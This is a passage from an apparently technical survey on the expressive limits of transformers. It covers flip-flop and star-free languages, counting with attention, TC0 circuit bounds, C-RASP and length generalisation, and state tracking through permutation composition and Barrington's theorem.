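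| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | write 1 | ignore | read 1 | write 0 | ignore | read 1 |
| Is it a write? | yes | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Position attended to | none | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| P: did the latest earlier write store a 1? | no | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Is it a wrong read? | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

The last row combines variables at the same position to mark a read as wrong if it returns 1 where P is false or 0 where P is true. The final position then rejects the string if it holds a wrong read or if another attention operation finds one at an earlier position.

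In the corresponding transformer, each variable is one entry of a position's vector, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The attention score is 1 at writes and 0 elsewhere, and ties go to the latest position, so the head attends to the latest write. If there is no earlier write, all scores tie at 0 and the head copies from the position just before. That position is not a write of 1, so the head copies "false", the correct default.

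Yang and colleagues also prove the converse, that every transformer of this kind corresponds to a temporal formula. Without position encodings, the number of values each vector can take does not grow with the length of the string. Suppose there are five symbols and one head per layer. After the first layer, a position's vector depends only on its own symbol and the symbol it copied, if any, so it has at most 5 × 6 = 30 possible values. After the second layer, it has at most 30 × 31 = 930. A fixed set of true-or-false variables can therefore describe the whole computation.

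Each "since" nested inside another adds a layer, and no construction can avoid this in general. For every k, there is a language that k + 1 layers can recognise but k layers cannot. It consists of the strings of a's, b's and c's that contain k + 1 a's in a row once the c's are deleted. An RNN needs only one more state for each extra a.

### Regular languages outside the class

An RNN can recognise every regular language, including those that are not star-free, which these transformers cannot recognise. By Schützenberger's theorem of 1965, a language is star-free exactly when its smallest automaton is counter-free, meaning that no string rearranges a set of states among themselves. In the parity automaton, the symbol 1 swaps the two states, so parity is not star-free. The language of even-length strings and the language of strings in which the number of a's is divisible by three are not star-free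 either. The automaton for (ab)\* also moves back and forth between two states, but no string swaps them, because a second a in a row leads to rejection, so (ab)\* is star-free.

With position encodings made from sines and cosines of rational frequencies, the transformers recognise exactly the regular languages in AC0, so they still cannot recognise parity.

The flip-flop is the basic building block of the star-free languages. Krohn and Rhodes proved that every finite automaton can be simulated by a chain of simpler machines, each of which reads the input and the states of the machines before it. For a counter-free automaton, each of these machines is a generalised flip-flop, in which every symbol either leaves the state alone or resets it to a fixed value. An attention head can simulate such a machine by looking up the latest reset, so the number of layers depends on the automaton but not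 on the length of the string. Other automata also need machines that permute their states, which unique hard attention cannot simulate in general.

### Soft attention with a fixed number of bits

Softmax attention has no built-in rule that picks the rightmost position. In *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, Li and Cotterell (2025) studied softmax transformers with a strict causal mask, no position encodings and a fixed number of bits per number. These transformers recognise exactly the languages definable in a weaker temporal logic, which replaces "since" with "past", an operator that expresses only that something was true at some earlier position. The corresponding automata never return to a state they have left.

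The automaton for a\*b\* meets this condition, since it only moves forward through its three states. The flip-flop automaton does not, because a write 1 followed by a write 0 can bring it back to a state it has left. Without position encodings, a head gives two identical vectors the same weight, however recent they are. It can therefore detect that a write 1 occurred, but not reliably whether a write 0 came after it.

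Li and Cotterell also found a way to avoid the rounding problem that affects a\*b\* on long strings. Suppose a head can attend equally to at most N positions before its weights round to zero. To check for an earlier b, one layer attends equally to all earlier b's, which works as long as there are no more than N. The network then marks each b for which this layer detected an earlier b. It marks at most N of them, because the check fails for any b with more than N b's before it. A second layer attends only to the marked b's, so its weights never round to zero. An earlier b exists if either layer detects one.

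*Unique Hard Attention* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2025) showed that hard attention has the same limits as fixed-precision softmax if ties go to the leftmost position instead of the rightmost. A leftmost head can find the first write but not the latest. Rightmost hard attention is therefore more powerful than softmax at fixed precision. With unlimited precision, softmax can be more powerful, because a head that averages can count over the whole string, as in the constructions for parity.

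Li and Cotterell's training experiments matched their theorem's predictions. They trained transformers and LSTMs on strings of up to 40 symbols from twelve languages and tested them on lengths from 41 to 500. The best transformer runs scored 100% on each of the five languages within the theoretical limit, and between 52.1% (parity) and 90.0% on the other seven. The best LSTM runs scored 100% on all twelve. Membership in one of the languages the transformers failed on depends only on the last symbol of the string. This is hard because the model gives its answer at an extra end-of-string token and has to locate the token just before it.

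However, the theorem does not fully explain these failures, because the models used 32-bit numbers and the test strings were too short for the attention weights to round to zero. Something about training, rather than rounding, must have kept the models within the predicted class.

Adding local heads, which attend only to a few preceding positions, extends the class. Li and Cotterell (2026) proved in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* that heads restricted to the previous position add a "previous" operator to the logic. The extended class includes (ab)\* and the strings that end in a, but still not every star-free language. It excludes any language whose smallest automaton has two states that can reach each other and some non-empty string that leaves both unchanged. The flip-flop automaton has this structure, since writes move it between its two states and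 "ignore" leaves both unchanged. Local heads do not help here because any number of ignored symbols can separate a read from its write.

In Li and Cotterell's experiments, neither of two popular position encodings made up for missing local heads, and both often lowered performance. Position encodings could still, in principle, close the gap between local and ordinary heads.

### Errors in trained transformers

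In 2023, Liu and colleagues tested whether ordinary transformers with softmax attention and position encodings learn the flip-flop. They trained models on strings of 512 tokens in which 80% of the instructions were ignores, 10% writes and 10% reads, and scored them only on the bits that follow reads. They tested the models on new strings of the same kind and on two rarer kinds. In the sparse strings, 98% of the instructions were ignores, so the latest write could be 200 or more instructions back. In the dense strings, only 10% were ignores, so the model had to attend to the latest of many writes. Each of these two tests contained about 350,000 reads.

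Liu and colleagues trained their main model, which had 6 layers and 19 million parameters, 500 times from different random starts. Transformers made no errors on strings like those in training, apart from a few runs of other models that had not finished learning. On the sparse and dense strings, however, most made occasional errors, which Liu and colleagues call attention glitches. The error rates varied widely between runs and between moments in the same run. An LSTM with only 133,000 parameters, trained for a twentieth as many steps, made no errors in any of 100 runs.

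Across more than 10,000 trained transformers, adding sparse and dense strings to the training data reduced errors the most. Even then, only 6 of 25 runs were free of errors. Larger models were not consistently better. Strong dropout on the token vectors, which randomly sets some of their entries to zero during training, cut errors on sparse strings about a hundredfold. An extra training term that rewarded concentrated attention also helped, but neither method eliminated the errors.

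Liu and colleagues give two possible causes. Softmax can spread its weight too thinly over a long string, so the latest write gets too little. Attention can also concentrate on the wrong position. In one small model, the head put almost all its weight on the first write instead of the latest.

They also tested language models of the time, such as GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, on a plain English version. Alice turns a light on or off, Bob eats fruit, and the model has to predict whether the light is on. Larger models did better, but accuracy fell as the text got longer. They suggest that similar errors inside language models cause some of the models' mistakes about facts stated in the text, but they did not test this. The results are also weak evidence about current models.

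Jerad and colleagues suggest that the errors arise because soft attention cannot locate the latest write. This is probably part of the explanation, but their theorem assumes no position encodings and inputs of unlimited length. At 512 tokens with position encodings, some runs got every read right, so a solution exists, but training usually fails to find it.

Jerad and colleagues also suggest encodings that favour recent tokens help a model imitate rightmost attention. The evidence is mixed. In the 2023 experiments, fixed position encodings helped on dense strings but had no clear benefit on sparse ones. A preference for recent tokens may hurt accuracy when the write is far away, because a nearby ignored token can outscore it. *TRA* (2025), which uses the flip-flop to test a modified attention, starts from a similar hypothesis that transformers fail on longer inputs because standard attention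 puts content and position in conflict.

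## Majority and balanced brackets: counting by averaging

The majority language consists of the strings of a's and b's that contain more a's than b's. A single attention head can decide it. Each a has the value +1 and each b has the value −1, and all attention scores are equal, so the last position computes the average of all the values. The network accepts if this average is above 0. The average is 1/3 for aab and −1/3 for abb. For a string of 1,000 symbols with 501 a's, the average is only 0.002, but the network still accepts.

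Majority, like parity, depends on the number of a's, not their order. But parity requires the exact number, while majority only requires knowing whether it is more than half, so majority tolerates small errors in the weights. Suppose an a counts as 1.002 instead of 1, an error as large as the one in the earlier parity example. For strings of 1,000 symbols, this changes the answer only when there are exactly 500 a's, which is the case for about 2.5% of them.

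Transformers with unique hard attention can recognise only languages in AC0. Majority is not in AC0, but a single averaging head can decide it. A recurrent network can also decide majority, by adding 1 for each a and subtracting 1 for each b, but it takes one step per symbol.

### Balanced brackets

A string of brackets is balanced if its brackets can be paired off, each "(" with a later ")". If each "(" counts as +1 and each ")" as −1, the running total must never fall below 0 and must end at 0. As with majority, no finite automaton can check this.

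A transformer with a causal mask can check whether brackets of a single type are balanced in two layers. Each opening bracket has the value +1 and each closing bracket −1. In the first layer, each position averages the values up to and including its own. This running average has the same sign as the running total, because dividing by the number of positions doesn't change the sign. The feedforward network then computes max(0, −average), which is positive exactly where the total is below 0. In the second layer, the last position averages these results. The transformer accepts if both this second average and the last position's own running average are 0.

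The table shows the computation for "(()))(". The string has three opening and three closing brackets, but the fifth symbol is a closing bracket with no matching opening bracket before it.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | ( | ( | ) | ) | ) | ( |
| Running total | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Running average | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 | −1/5 | 0 |
| max(0, −average) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/5 | 0 |

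The last row averages to 1/30, so the network rejects. As with a\*b\*, this average can shrink to about 1/n², so longer strings need more precise arithmetic.

An LSTM stores the running total directly in its memory cell, which follows the rule cₜ = fₜcₜ₋₁ + iₜgₜ, where fₜ and iₜ are gates between 0 and 1, and gₜ lies between −1 and 1. If both gates stay at 1 and gₜ is +1 or −1, the cell goes up or down by 1 at each step. Simple RNNs and GRUs, another common kind of recurrent network, cannot count this way because their states stay between −1 and 1. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav proved in 2018 that, at finite precision, this difference lets LSTMs recognise languages that simple RNNs and GRUs cannot. They also found that LSTMs trained on strings of a's followed by equally many b's used their cells as counters.

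The LSTM stores a whole number and the transformer stores a fraction, but both need a number of bits proportional to log n. This is easy to supply in practice, since a 32-bit floating-point number can exactly represent every whole number up to about 16.8 million. The main difference is in time, since the LSTM takes one step per bracket while the transformer needs two layers at any length.

Counting is not enough when there are several types of bracket. The string "([)]" has one opening and one closing bracket of each type, but the order is wrong. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, strings of 20 opening brackets of two types, and each needs a different sequence of closing brackets. Two counters that go up to 20 have only 441 combinations of values. An RNN therefore needs a stack, or a state whose number of bits grows with the depth. A transformer can instead use the running total to measure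 depth. At each closing bracket, it looks up the latest opening bracket at the same depth and compares the types. In "([)]", the look-up for ")" returns the "[" at depth 2, so the network rejects the string. The network can do all the look-ups at once, but its heads have to match depths as well as take averages.

### Why transformers are in TC0

Averaging takes transformers beyond AC0, but Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that it does not take them beyond TC0. They assume a fixed number of layers and log precision, so that each position's vector fits into c log₂ n bits for some constant c. They then replace the transformer with a circuit, one operation at a time:

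1. **Small functions.** A function of c log₂ n bits has only n^c possible inputs, so a look-up table of polynomial size and depth 3 can compute it. This is the same kind of table that Hao and colleagues used for hard attention.
2. **Scores.** The score of position j for position i depends only on the two positions' vectors, which have 2c log₂ n bits in total. One look-up table for each pair of positions computes all the scores at once.
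3. **The sum of the scores.** To turn scores into weights, each position has to add n numbers. Threshold gates can do this at a constant depth, which we can call s.
4. **Weighted values.** Each weighted value depends on one score, one sum and one vector, so a look-up table of depth 3 is enough again. A second sum of n numbers, also of depth s, gives the output of the head.
5. **The feedforward network.** Its output at each position depends on a fixed number of small vectors, so it takes one more look-up table.

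Each layer adds 3 + s + 3 + s + 3 = 9 + 2s to the depth, and the initial token vectors add another 3. A transformer with L layers therefore becomes a circuit of depth 3 + (9 + 2s)L, which does not depend on the number of tokens n. For 30 layers, the depth is 273 + 60s.

The sums are the only step that needs more than AND, OR and NOT gates. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least k of its inputs are 1, and a majority gate with some constant inputs can compute the same function. To count the 1s in 10110, the circuit has a gate for "at least 1", another for "at least 2", and so on up to 5. The gate for 3 outputs 1 and the gate for 4 outputs 0, so the count is exactly 3, and a few more gates convert it to binary.

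The same method adds n whole numbers of c log₂ n bits each. A bit worth 8 counts as eight inputs. The total is at most n^(c+1), so a circuit with one gate for each possible total needs only polynomially many gates. Floating-point numbers need more care, because their exponents allow much larger values. Merrill and Sabharwal scale them up to whole numbers with polynomially many bits, add these exactly and round the result. They rely on a classical theorem that threshold circuits can add n numbers of n bits each in constant depth.

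The circuits also have to be uniform. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a Turing machine with logarithmic memory can write out the circuit for any n. The machine only has to track the current layer, position and row of the look-up table. It can fill in each row because Merrill and Sabharwal assume the score and feedforward functions need little memory to compute.

The same analysis shows why the proof fails for recurrent networks. With log precision, an RNN's update is also a small function, so a circuit of depth 3 can compute it. But each update needs the result of the previous one, so the whole circuit for n tokens has depth 3n, or 3,000 for 1,000 tokens.

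The proof doesn't depend on the formulas for the scores or the feedforward network, as long as they are functions of a few small vectors. Changing the score function, layer normalisation or activation function therefore leaves a log-precision transformer in TC0.

In the other direction, Merrill and Sabharwal also prove that a transformer with 2d layers can evaluate any threshold circuit of depth d if the input contains a description of the circuit. For each level of the circuit, one layer fetches each gate's inputs and the next averages them. For example, a gate that requires at least three of its five inputs to be 1 outputs 1 when the average is at least 3/5. The transformer uses position encodings i/n and average hard attention, and its weights are the same for every circuit of depth d.

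### More and less precision

The TC0 upper bound does not depend on the assumption of log precision. In *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*, Chiang (2024) showed that softmax transformers stay in TC0 even if the number of bits of precision grows as any fixed power of n. With average hard attention, rational weights and no layer normalisation, the bound holds even for exact arithmetic.

For the exact case, Chiang writes each number as a ratio of two whole numbers. The sum of n such fractions can be about n times as long as each one, so after L layers a number may need on the order of n^L times as many bits as the position encodings. For 1,000 tokens and three layers this is a factor of a billion, but the length is still polynomial in n because L is fixed. TC0 circuits can add, multiply and divide whole numbers of polynomial length, so they can carry out the whole computation. For softmax,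 Chiang also approximates the exponential function with the first terms of its Taylor series.

This leaves exact softmax over the real numbers. Chiang proves that any language a softmax transformer recognises is in TC0 if the network's output always stays at least some minimum distance from the boundary between yes and no. This distance may be as small as 2^(−p(n)), where p is a polynomial, so a transformer that recognised a language outside TC0 would have to rely on extremely small differences. Ehrmuth and Strieker (2026), in *Average Attention Transformers and Arithmetic Circuits*, also use exact real numbers. They match a generalised transformer with average hard attention to constant-depth circuits whose gates add, multiply and take signs, so exact arithmetic does not remove the restriction on depth there either.

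The lower limit for a constant number of bits, AC0, holds even if the vectors become longer as a power of n, according to Kolaitis and Sengupta. They add that both limits are essentially tight for vectors of this kind: transformers with constant precision can then recognise everything in AC0, and those with log precision everything in TC0. (A later section reaches TC0 exactly by adding blank tokens instead.)

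Real models have a fixed number of bits, so strictly the AC0 limit applies to them. How soon it matters depends on the number format. A common 16-bit format, bfloat16, has only 8 significant bits, so a sum that adds 1 at a time and rounds after each step stops growing at 256. Hardware usually keeps such sums in 32 bits, which raises the limit to about 16.8 million. Real models can therefore count at practical lengths, where log precision is probably the better description of them.

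### The parallelism tradeoff

Merrill and Sabharwal use the transformer's design to explain their theorem. TC0 contains problems that a parallel machine with enough processors can solve in constant time, and transformers have a fixed number of parallel layers. From this they "speculatively introduce" a general principle, the parallelism tradeoff, that any architecture "as parallelizable as the transformer will obey limitations similar to it". Since training at very large scale depends on parallelism, they see a potential weakness in the approach of scaling up language models.

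They also mention the opposite possibility, that the limits help learning by narrowing the set of functions a model can represent, but say they have no evidence for this.

Part of the tradeoff follows almost from the definitions. The proof above applies to any architecture with a fixed number of layers, each built from small functions and sums. It is uncertain whether large-scale training needs this much parallelism. The theorem would not apply to a network whose depth grows like log n, and such a network might train nearly as fast. A later section covers recurrent networks of this kind.

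The theorem rules out exact solutions to several well-known problems, usually assuming that two complexity classes differ. The table combines the list in Merrill and Sabharwal with an example from Chiang.

| Problem | Conjecture needed |
|---|---|
| Is this formula of trues, falses, ands, ors and nots true? | TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Are there non-negative numbers x with Ax = b? | TC0 ≠ P |
| Can this context-free grammar produce this string? | TC0 ≠ P |
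| Is this set of if-then rules (Horn clauses) consistent? | TC0 ≠ P |
| Can some choice of values make this logical formula true (SAT)? | TC0 ≠ NP |
| Is there a sequence of actions that reaches this goal? | None |
| What is the permanent of this matrix? | None |

Balanced brackets are close to the limit of what transformers can do. Transformers can check that the brackets match in a formula such as Chiang's example, (0 ∧ ¬1) ∨ (¬0 ∧ 1), because this is a counting task. Deciding whether such a formula is true is the NC1-complete problem described earlier.

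Merrill and Sabharwal state the second problem without requiring non-negative numbers, but that version is easier and has efficient parallel algorithms, so ruling it out takes a stronger conjecture. The limit on planning needs no conjecture, because the general form of planning is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory, which is provably larger than L and therefore larger than uniform TC0. For the permanent, Merrill and Sabharwal needed a conjecture because Allender's proof covers only circuits that meet a stricter uniformity condition. Chiang's version of the theorem meets that condition, so the limit no longer depends on a conjecture.

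Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge that these limits are asymptotic, and that a transformer may solve the same problems easily on short inputs. In their construction, a transformer with 60 layers can evaluate any formula nested 30 levels deep, if the input presents it as a circuit. A balanced formula of this depth can have a billion inputs, more than any current model can read. But a lopsided formula, in which each operation applies to the result of the one before, reaches a depth of 1,000 with about 1,000 inputs. For such formulas, the number of layers could matter even at ordinary input lengths.

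The limits also concern exact solutions in the worst case. A model that answers correctly for 99% of formulas does not contradict the theorem, and the instances that come up in practice may be much easier than the worst ones. Merrill and Sabharwal reply that the limits often extend to approximate solutions, for problems that theorists have shown are also hard to approximate. This reply doesn't address a model that is right most of the time. The theorem also applies only to a single pass, because a model that reads its own output back has more sequential steps. It is therefore most useful as a guide to which tasks need more layers or steps as the input grows, and we cannot use it to predict whether a particular model will fail on a particular input.

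### A programming language for counting

We also can't infer much from TC0 about what transformers learn. Parity and the flip-flop are both in TC0, yet trained transformers make errors on both. A smaller class based on counting predicts these failures better.

Yang and Chiang (2024), in *Counting Like Transformers*, defined this class with a programming language called C-RASP. It resembles B-RASP, but its variables can hold whole numbers as well as truth values, and its basic operation counts positions instead of looking one up:

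C(i) := # [j ≤ i] P(j)

This is the number of positions up to i where P is true. A program can also add, subtract and compare counts, and combine truth values with and, or and not. The program for balanced brackets has four steps:

1. At each position, count the opening brackets so far and the closing brackets so far.
2. Mark the position if there are more closing brackets than opening ones.
3. Count the marks.
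4. Accept if, at the last position, there are no marks and the two bracket counts are equal.

Yang and Chiang proved that a softmax transformer with a causal mask and no position encodings can run any C-RASP program on inputs of any length. A head that attends equally to a start token and the first i symbols turns a count C(i) into C(i)/(i+1). Two counts at the same position have the same denominator, so the network can compare them without undoing the division. It also stores each number with its negative, so the entries of each vector average to zero and layer normalisation only rescales them.

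C-RASP can define some languages high in the Chomsky hierarchy, such as the context-sensitive language of strings with n a's, then n b's, then n c's. But it cannot define parity, because it can compare counts but not test whether a count is even. It also cannot define the flip-flop, because a program can count how many times each bit was written, but those counts don't determine which write came last. C-RASP can therefore define some languages outside AC0, such as majority, but not all the languages inside it.

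Zhou and colleagues conjectured that transformers generalise to longer inputs on tasks with short programs in a language related to C-RASP. In 2025, Huang and colleagues made this precise using C-RASP and proved that an idealised learner generalises to longer strings on every C-RASP language. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) explains that the proof uses a sequence of transformers trained on longer and longer strings, and shows that they settle on a single algorithm. Versions of the guarantee exist for transformers with and without position encodings. The proof does not show that ordinary training behaves like the idealised learner, so the evidence that C-RASP predicts how real models generalise comes from experiments.

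Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test so far in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*. They first worked out exactly which regular languages are in C-RASP. The building blocks are brackets of limited depth, such as (ab)\*, where a opens a bracket and b immediately closes it. These replace the flip-flops and permutations in Krohn and Rhodes's theorem, neither of which C-RASP can express. The characterisation also gives an algorithm that decides whether a regular language is in C-RASP, in time polynomial in the size of an algebraic description of the language.

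Yang, Veseli and colleagues then trained small GPT-2 models on 125 regular languages, with strings of up to 50 symbols, and tested them on strings of up to 500. The models had to predict the state of the automaton after every symbol. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect on the languages in C-RASP and fell quickly on the others. But the researchers removed position encodings, chose the model settings partly by accuracy on the longest strings, and plotted the best successful run for each language. The experiment shows what training can achieve under good conditions, so a typical run may do worse.

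Two languages with very similar automata show how fine the distinction is. Strings in the first consist of blocks ab and bbaa, and strings in the second consist of blocks ab and aabb. Transformers generalised only on the first. If each a counts as +1 and each b as −1, the running total in the first language is −1 at two points in a block bbaa, after the first b and after the first a. A network has to tell these points apart because different symbols must follow. Each complete bbaa passes through −1 twice and −2 once, while ab passes through neither. The number of visits to −1 is therefore exactly twice the number of visits to −2 at the second point, and one more than twice that number at the first, so a network can tell the points apart by counting.

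In the second language, the total is 1 both after the first a and after the first b of a block aabb. But the total also reaches 1 in every block ab, and no fixed linear formula in the numbers of visits to 0, 1 and 2 distinguishes the two positions in aabb. Yang, Veseli and colleagues' criterion confirms that no C-RASP program recognises this language.

C-RASP only partly characterises what transformers can learn efficiently, according to *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025). The paper proved that C-RASP can express only linear conditions on the numbers of symbols in a string, such as "more a's than b's". Softmax transformers can also express polynomial conditions, such as "the number of a's squared is at least the number of b's", even without position encodings or a mask. Trained transformers learned conditions of this kind.

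### How long the training strings must be

The 2025 guarantee holds in the limit as training strings get longer, but it doesn't specify a length that is enough. This matters because training on longer examples can help where making the model larger does not. In 2021 experiments by Nogueira and colleagues, models with between 50 million and 3 billion parameters learned to add 15-digit numbers but could not add 20-digit ones. Models trained on 30 digits could generalise to 60.

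*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer et al., 2026), which reports these experiments, also proves that no algorithm can compute a sufficient training length for C-RASP programs in general, given a limit on their size. Such an algorithm would let us check whether two programs define the same language by comparing them on all strings up to that length. We could then check whether a program accepts any string by comparing it with one that rejects everything. But a C-RASP program can encode a system of polynomial equations, with the number of x's in the string as the value of the unknown x. The program accepts some string only if the equations have a solution in whole numbers, and Matiyasevich proved that no algorithm can decide this for all equations.

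The result already holds for programs with two levels of counting, where one count depends on another. This is a worst-case result, and simpler programs have much better bounds. Chen, Ma and Li showed in 2025 that for programs with one level of counting, such as the one for majority, the necessary length is polynomial in the largest constant in the program.

Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues also bound the length of training strings needed for fixed-precision transformers. These transformers correspond to a fragment of C-RASP that can compare a count with a constant but not with another count, so it can express "at least three a's" but not majority. For this fragment, training strings of length exponential in the size of the program are enough, and in the worst case at least one must be that long.

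Bounds of this kind help explain an apparent counterexample to the C-RASP hypothesis. Parity is not in C-RASP, but parity for strings with at most 50 a's is, because a program can list the 26 allowed counts (0, 2, 4, ..., 50). Under the hypothesis, transformers should therefore generalise on it, but they did not in the experiments described earlier. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* explains this by the length of the program. The list grows in proportion to the cap k, while a program for "more than k a's" only needs to store k, which takes about log₂ k bits.

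The paper proves that the number of training strings needed is at most exponential in the size of the program, improving on the double exponential bound from earlier work. The proof shows that any two different programs disagree on some string with a short compressed description, such as "a, 1,000 times, then b". The bound is polynomial in k for "more than k a's" but exponential in k for capped parity. An upper bound doesn't show that this many strings are necessary, so it explains the failure only if it is close to the number actually needed.

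Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, compare training on longer strings with training on more strings. They study fixed-precision transformers without position encodings, whose automata never return to a state they have left. For any two such networks, there is a length C such that if they agree on all strings up to length C, they agree on every string. Training only on strings shorter than C does not guarantee agreement on longer ones.

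When the training strings have length exactly C, the bound on their number is very high, because a random string may be very unlikely to pass through the longest chain of states. With two symbols and C = 15, the chance can be as low as 1 in 32,768. At length 30 it is at least 57%, so doubling the length reduces the bound by a factor of almost 19,000. Beyond length 30, making the strings longer helps much less, and adding more strings matters more.

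The theorem assumes an idealised learner, such as one that picks at random among all the weights that fit the training data. The values of C it guarantees can also be far too large to use in practice. But the predicted tradeoff also appeared in experiments. When Henry and colleagues fixed the total number of training tokens and tested on strings five times as long as those in training, training on fewer but longer strings could give much higher accuracy.

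## Composing permutations: keeping track of a changing state

In a shell game, someone shuffles cups and a player tries to keep track of which one hides the ball. In a harder version, the player has to keep track of every cup. Suppose five objects, A to E, stand in places 1 to 5, and a reader follows written instructions to swap the objects in places 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 2 and 4. The row changes from ABCDE to CBADE, then to CBEDA, then to CDEBA, so E ends up in place 3. If the first two swaps came in the opposite order, E would end up in place 1.

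*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) uses the shell game as its main example of state tracking, the task of working out the final state of the world from a text describing a sequence of updates to it. The order of the symbols makes no difference in parity and majority, and a write in the flip-flop erases everything before it. In the shell game, every swap can affect the answer, as can the order of the swaps.

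A permutation is a rearrangement of objects, and five objects have 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 permutations. These permutations form the symmetric group S5 under composition, which means doing one and then the next. The word problem for S5 is to find the single permutation equivalent to a sequence of permutations. As a formal language, it consists of the sequences that return every object to its starting place.

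A finite automaton with 120 states, one for each arrangement, recognises this language, so it is regular. A single-layer nonlinear RNN can also recognise it by storing the current arrangement in its hidden state. Five states are enough to follow only one object.

### Barrington's theorem

Barrington proved in the 1980s that the word problem for S5 is NC1-complete. It belongs to NC1 because a tree of small circuits can compose the permutations in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on. Surprisingly, it is also as hard as any problem in NC1, including the evaluation of Boolean formulas. To prove this, Barrington translated each formula into a sequence of permutations that moves all five objects around a single cycle if the formula is true and returns every object to where it started if the formula is false.

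The translation relies on two particular permutations. Call them P and Q:

- P moves the object in place 1 to place 2, the one in 2 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 5, and 5 to 1.
- Q moves the object in place 1 to place 3, the one in 3 to 5, 5 to 4, 4 to 2, and 2 to 1.

If we now do P, then Q, then P backwards, then Q backwards, the object in place 1 goes to 2, then to 1, then to 5, and ends up in place 3. Similarly, the object in 3 ends up in 2, 2 in 5, 5 in 4, and 4 in 1, so the result is again a cycle through all five places. But if we leave out both P steps, Q and its reverse cancel and nothing moves. The same happens if we leave out both Q steps. The sequence therefore works like an AND gate, moving the objects only if both P and Q are present.

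The full translation builds up a formula from its parts:

1. **Input bits.** A bit x becomes a single permutation, which is P if x is 1 and "do nothing" if x is 0.
2. **NOT.** Append the reverse of the cycle that stands for "true". If the formula was true, the two cancel. If it was false, the reverse cycle remains, and it also passes through all five places.
3. **AND.** Combine the sequences for the two parts in the pattern above, using the first part for P and the second for Q.
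4. **OR.** Build it from AND and NOT, since "x or y" means "not (not x and not y)".

Renaming the five places turns any cycle through all of them into any other such cycle, so the output of one gate can always serve as an input to the next. Each AND or OR multiplies the length of the sequence by at most four. A NOT adds no length because its extra permutation can be combined with the one next to it. A formula with 10 levels of gates therefore becomes a sequence of at most 4¹⁰ permutations, or about a million. A formula of depth c log₂ n becomes a sequence of length at most n^(2c), which is polynomial in n.

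Each permutation in the sequence depends on at most one input bit, so the translation takes almost no computation. Constant-depth circuits with majority gates can therefore solve the shell game with five objects if and only if TC0 equals NC1.

Log-precision transformers stay within TC0, so no such transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve the shell game at every length unless TC0 = NC1. Following one object is just as hard as following all five, because Barrington's cycles move every object, so it is enough to check whether the first one has moved. An automaton with five states can follow one object at every length, which these transformers probably cannot do.

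For weaker transformers, the limit can be proved without relying on a conjecture. With only two objects, the shell game is the parity problem, where each 1 swaps the objects and each 0 leaves them alone. Transformers with unique hard attention, or with a fixed number of bits per number, cannot compute parity, so they cannot solve the shell game.

Merrill and colleagues find the same structure in more familiar tasks, such as tracking the entries of a list as a Python program swaps them, or coins as five people trade them in a story. They also work out a version for chess, where the input gives each move's starting and target squares and the task is to compute the final board. They place a rook and four queens side by side and translate each permutation into a fixed series of moves that rearranges these pieces, so this task is NC1-complete too. It may be easier with standard chess notation,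 which also names the type of piece that moves.

Like the earlier limits, these concern the worst case. Real chess games contain few long shuffles of this kind, and a model can often determine where a piece is from that piece's last move alone.

### Why the Chomsky hierarchy gives the wrong order

The shell game is on the lowest level of the Chomsky hierarchy, along with a\*b\*. Balanced brackets are one level higher, and the strings of n a's, n b's and n c's are higher still. Transformers can recognise both of these higher-level languages but probably not the shell game.

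The hierarchy ranks these two problems in the wrong order for transformers because it is based on how much memory they need. Balanced brackets need a counter of unlimited size, but a sum is the same in any order, so averaging heads can do all the additions at once. The shell game needs very little memory, but its updates do not commute, so no simple total gives the answer.

### Eight swaps in three rounds

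The swaps must stay in order, but they can be grouped in any way because composition is associative, meaning that (ab)c = a(bc). A machine can therefore compose the second half of a sequence before it knows the result of the first half. Suppose the eight swaps are 1–3, 3–5, 2–4, 1–2, 4–5, 2–3, 1–5 and 2–4. The table shows what each group of swaps would do to the row ABCDE.

| Round | Groups of swaps | Effect of each group on ABCDE |
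|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 2, 3 to 4, 5 to 6, 7 to 8 | CBEDA, DACBE, ACBED, EDCBA |
| 2 | 1 to 4, 5 to 8 | DCEBA, DEBCA |
| 3 | 1 to 8 | BACED |

In the last round, for example, the machine combines DCEBA with DEBCA. The D at the start of DEBCA means that place 1 receives whatever was in place 4. The first four swaps left B in place 4, so B comes first in the final row. The other four letters follow in the same way. Doing the eight swaps one at a time also gives BACED, but in eight steps instead of three. For 1,000 swaps, combining in pairs takes 10 rounds instead of 1,000 steps.

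A parallel scan extends this method to give the arrangement after every swap, not only the last. In the first round, each position combines its own swap with the one just before it. In the second round, it combines its result with the result two positions back, and in the third, with the result four positions back. After three rounds, each position's result covers the last eight swaps, or all the swaps so far if there are fewer. For eight swaps, the scan needs 17 compositions in total, while an RNN needs 7.

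A transformer can use one layer for each round, so the number of layers must grow like log n. A later section covers what transformers of this depth can do in general. In each layer, an attention head fetches the result from the right distance back, and the feedforward network looks up the composition in a table of 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries. Wider layers reduce the depth slightly. With a table of about 1.7 million entries, each layer could combine three permutations, and 1,000 swaps would take 7 rounds instead of 10.

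The scan also needs more memory at each position than an RNN does. An RNN that follows one object stores which of five places the object is in. A position in the middle of a scan has no information about where the object was before its group of swaps, so it has to store where the object would end up from each of the five places, which is a full permutation with 120 possible values.

### Automata with constant-depth shortcuts

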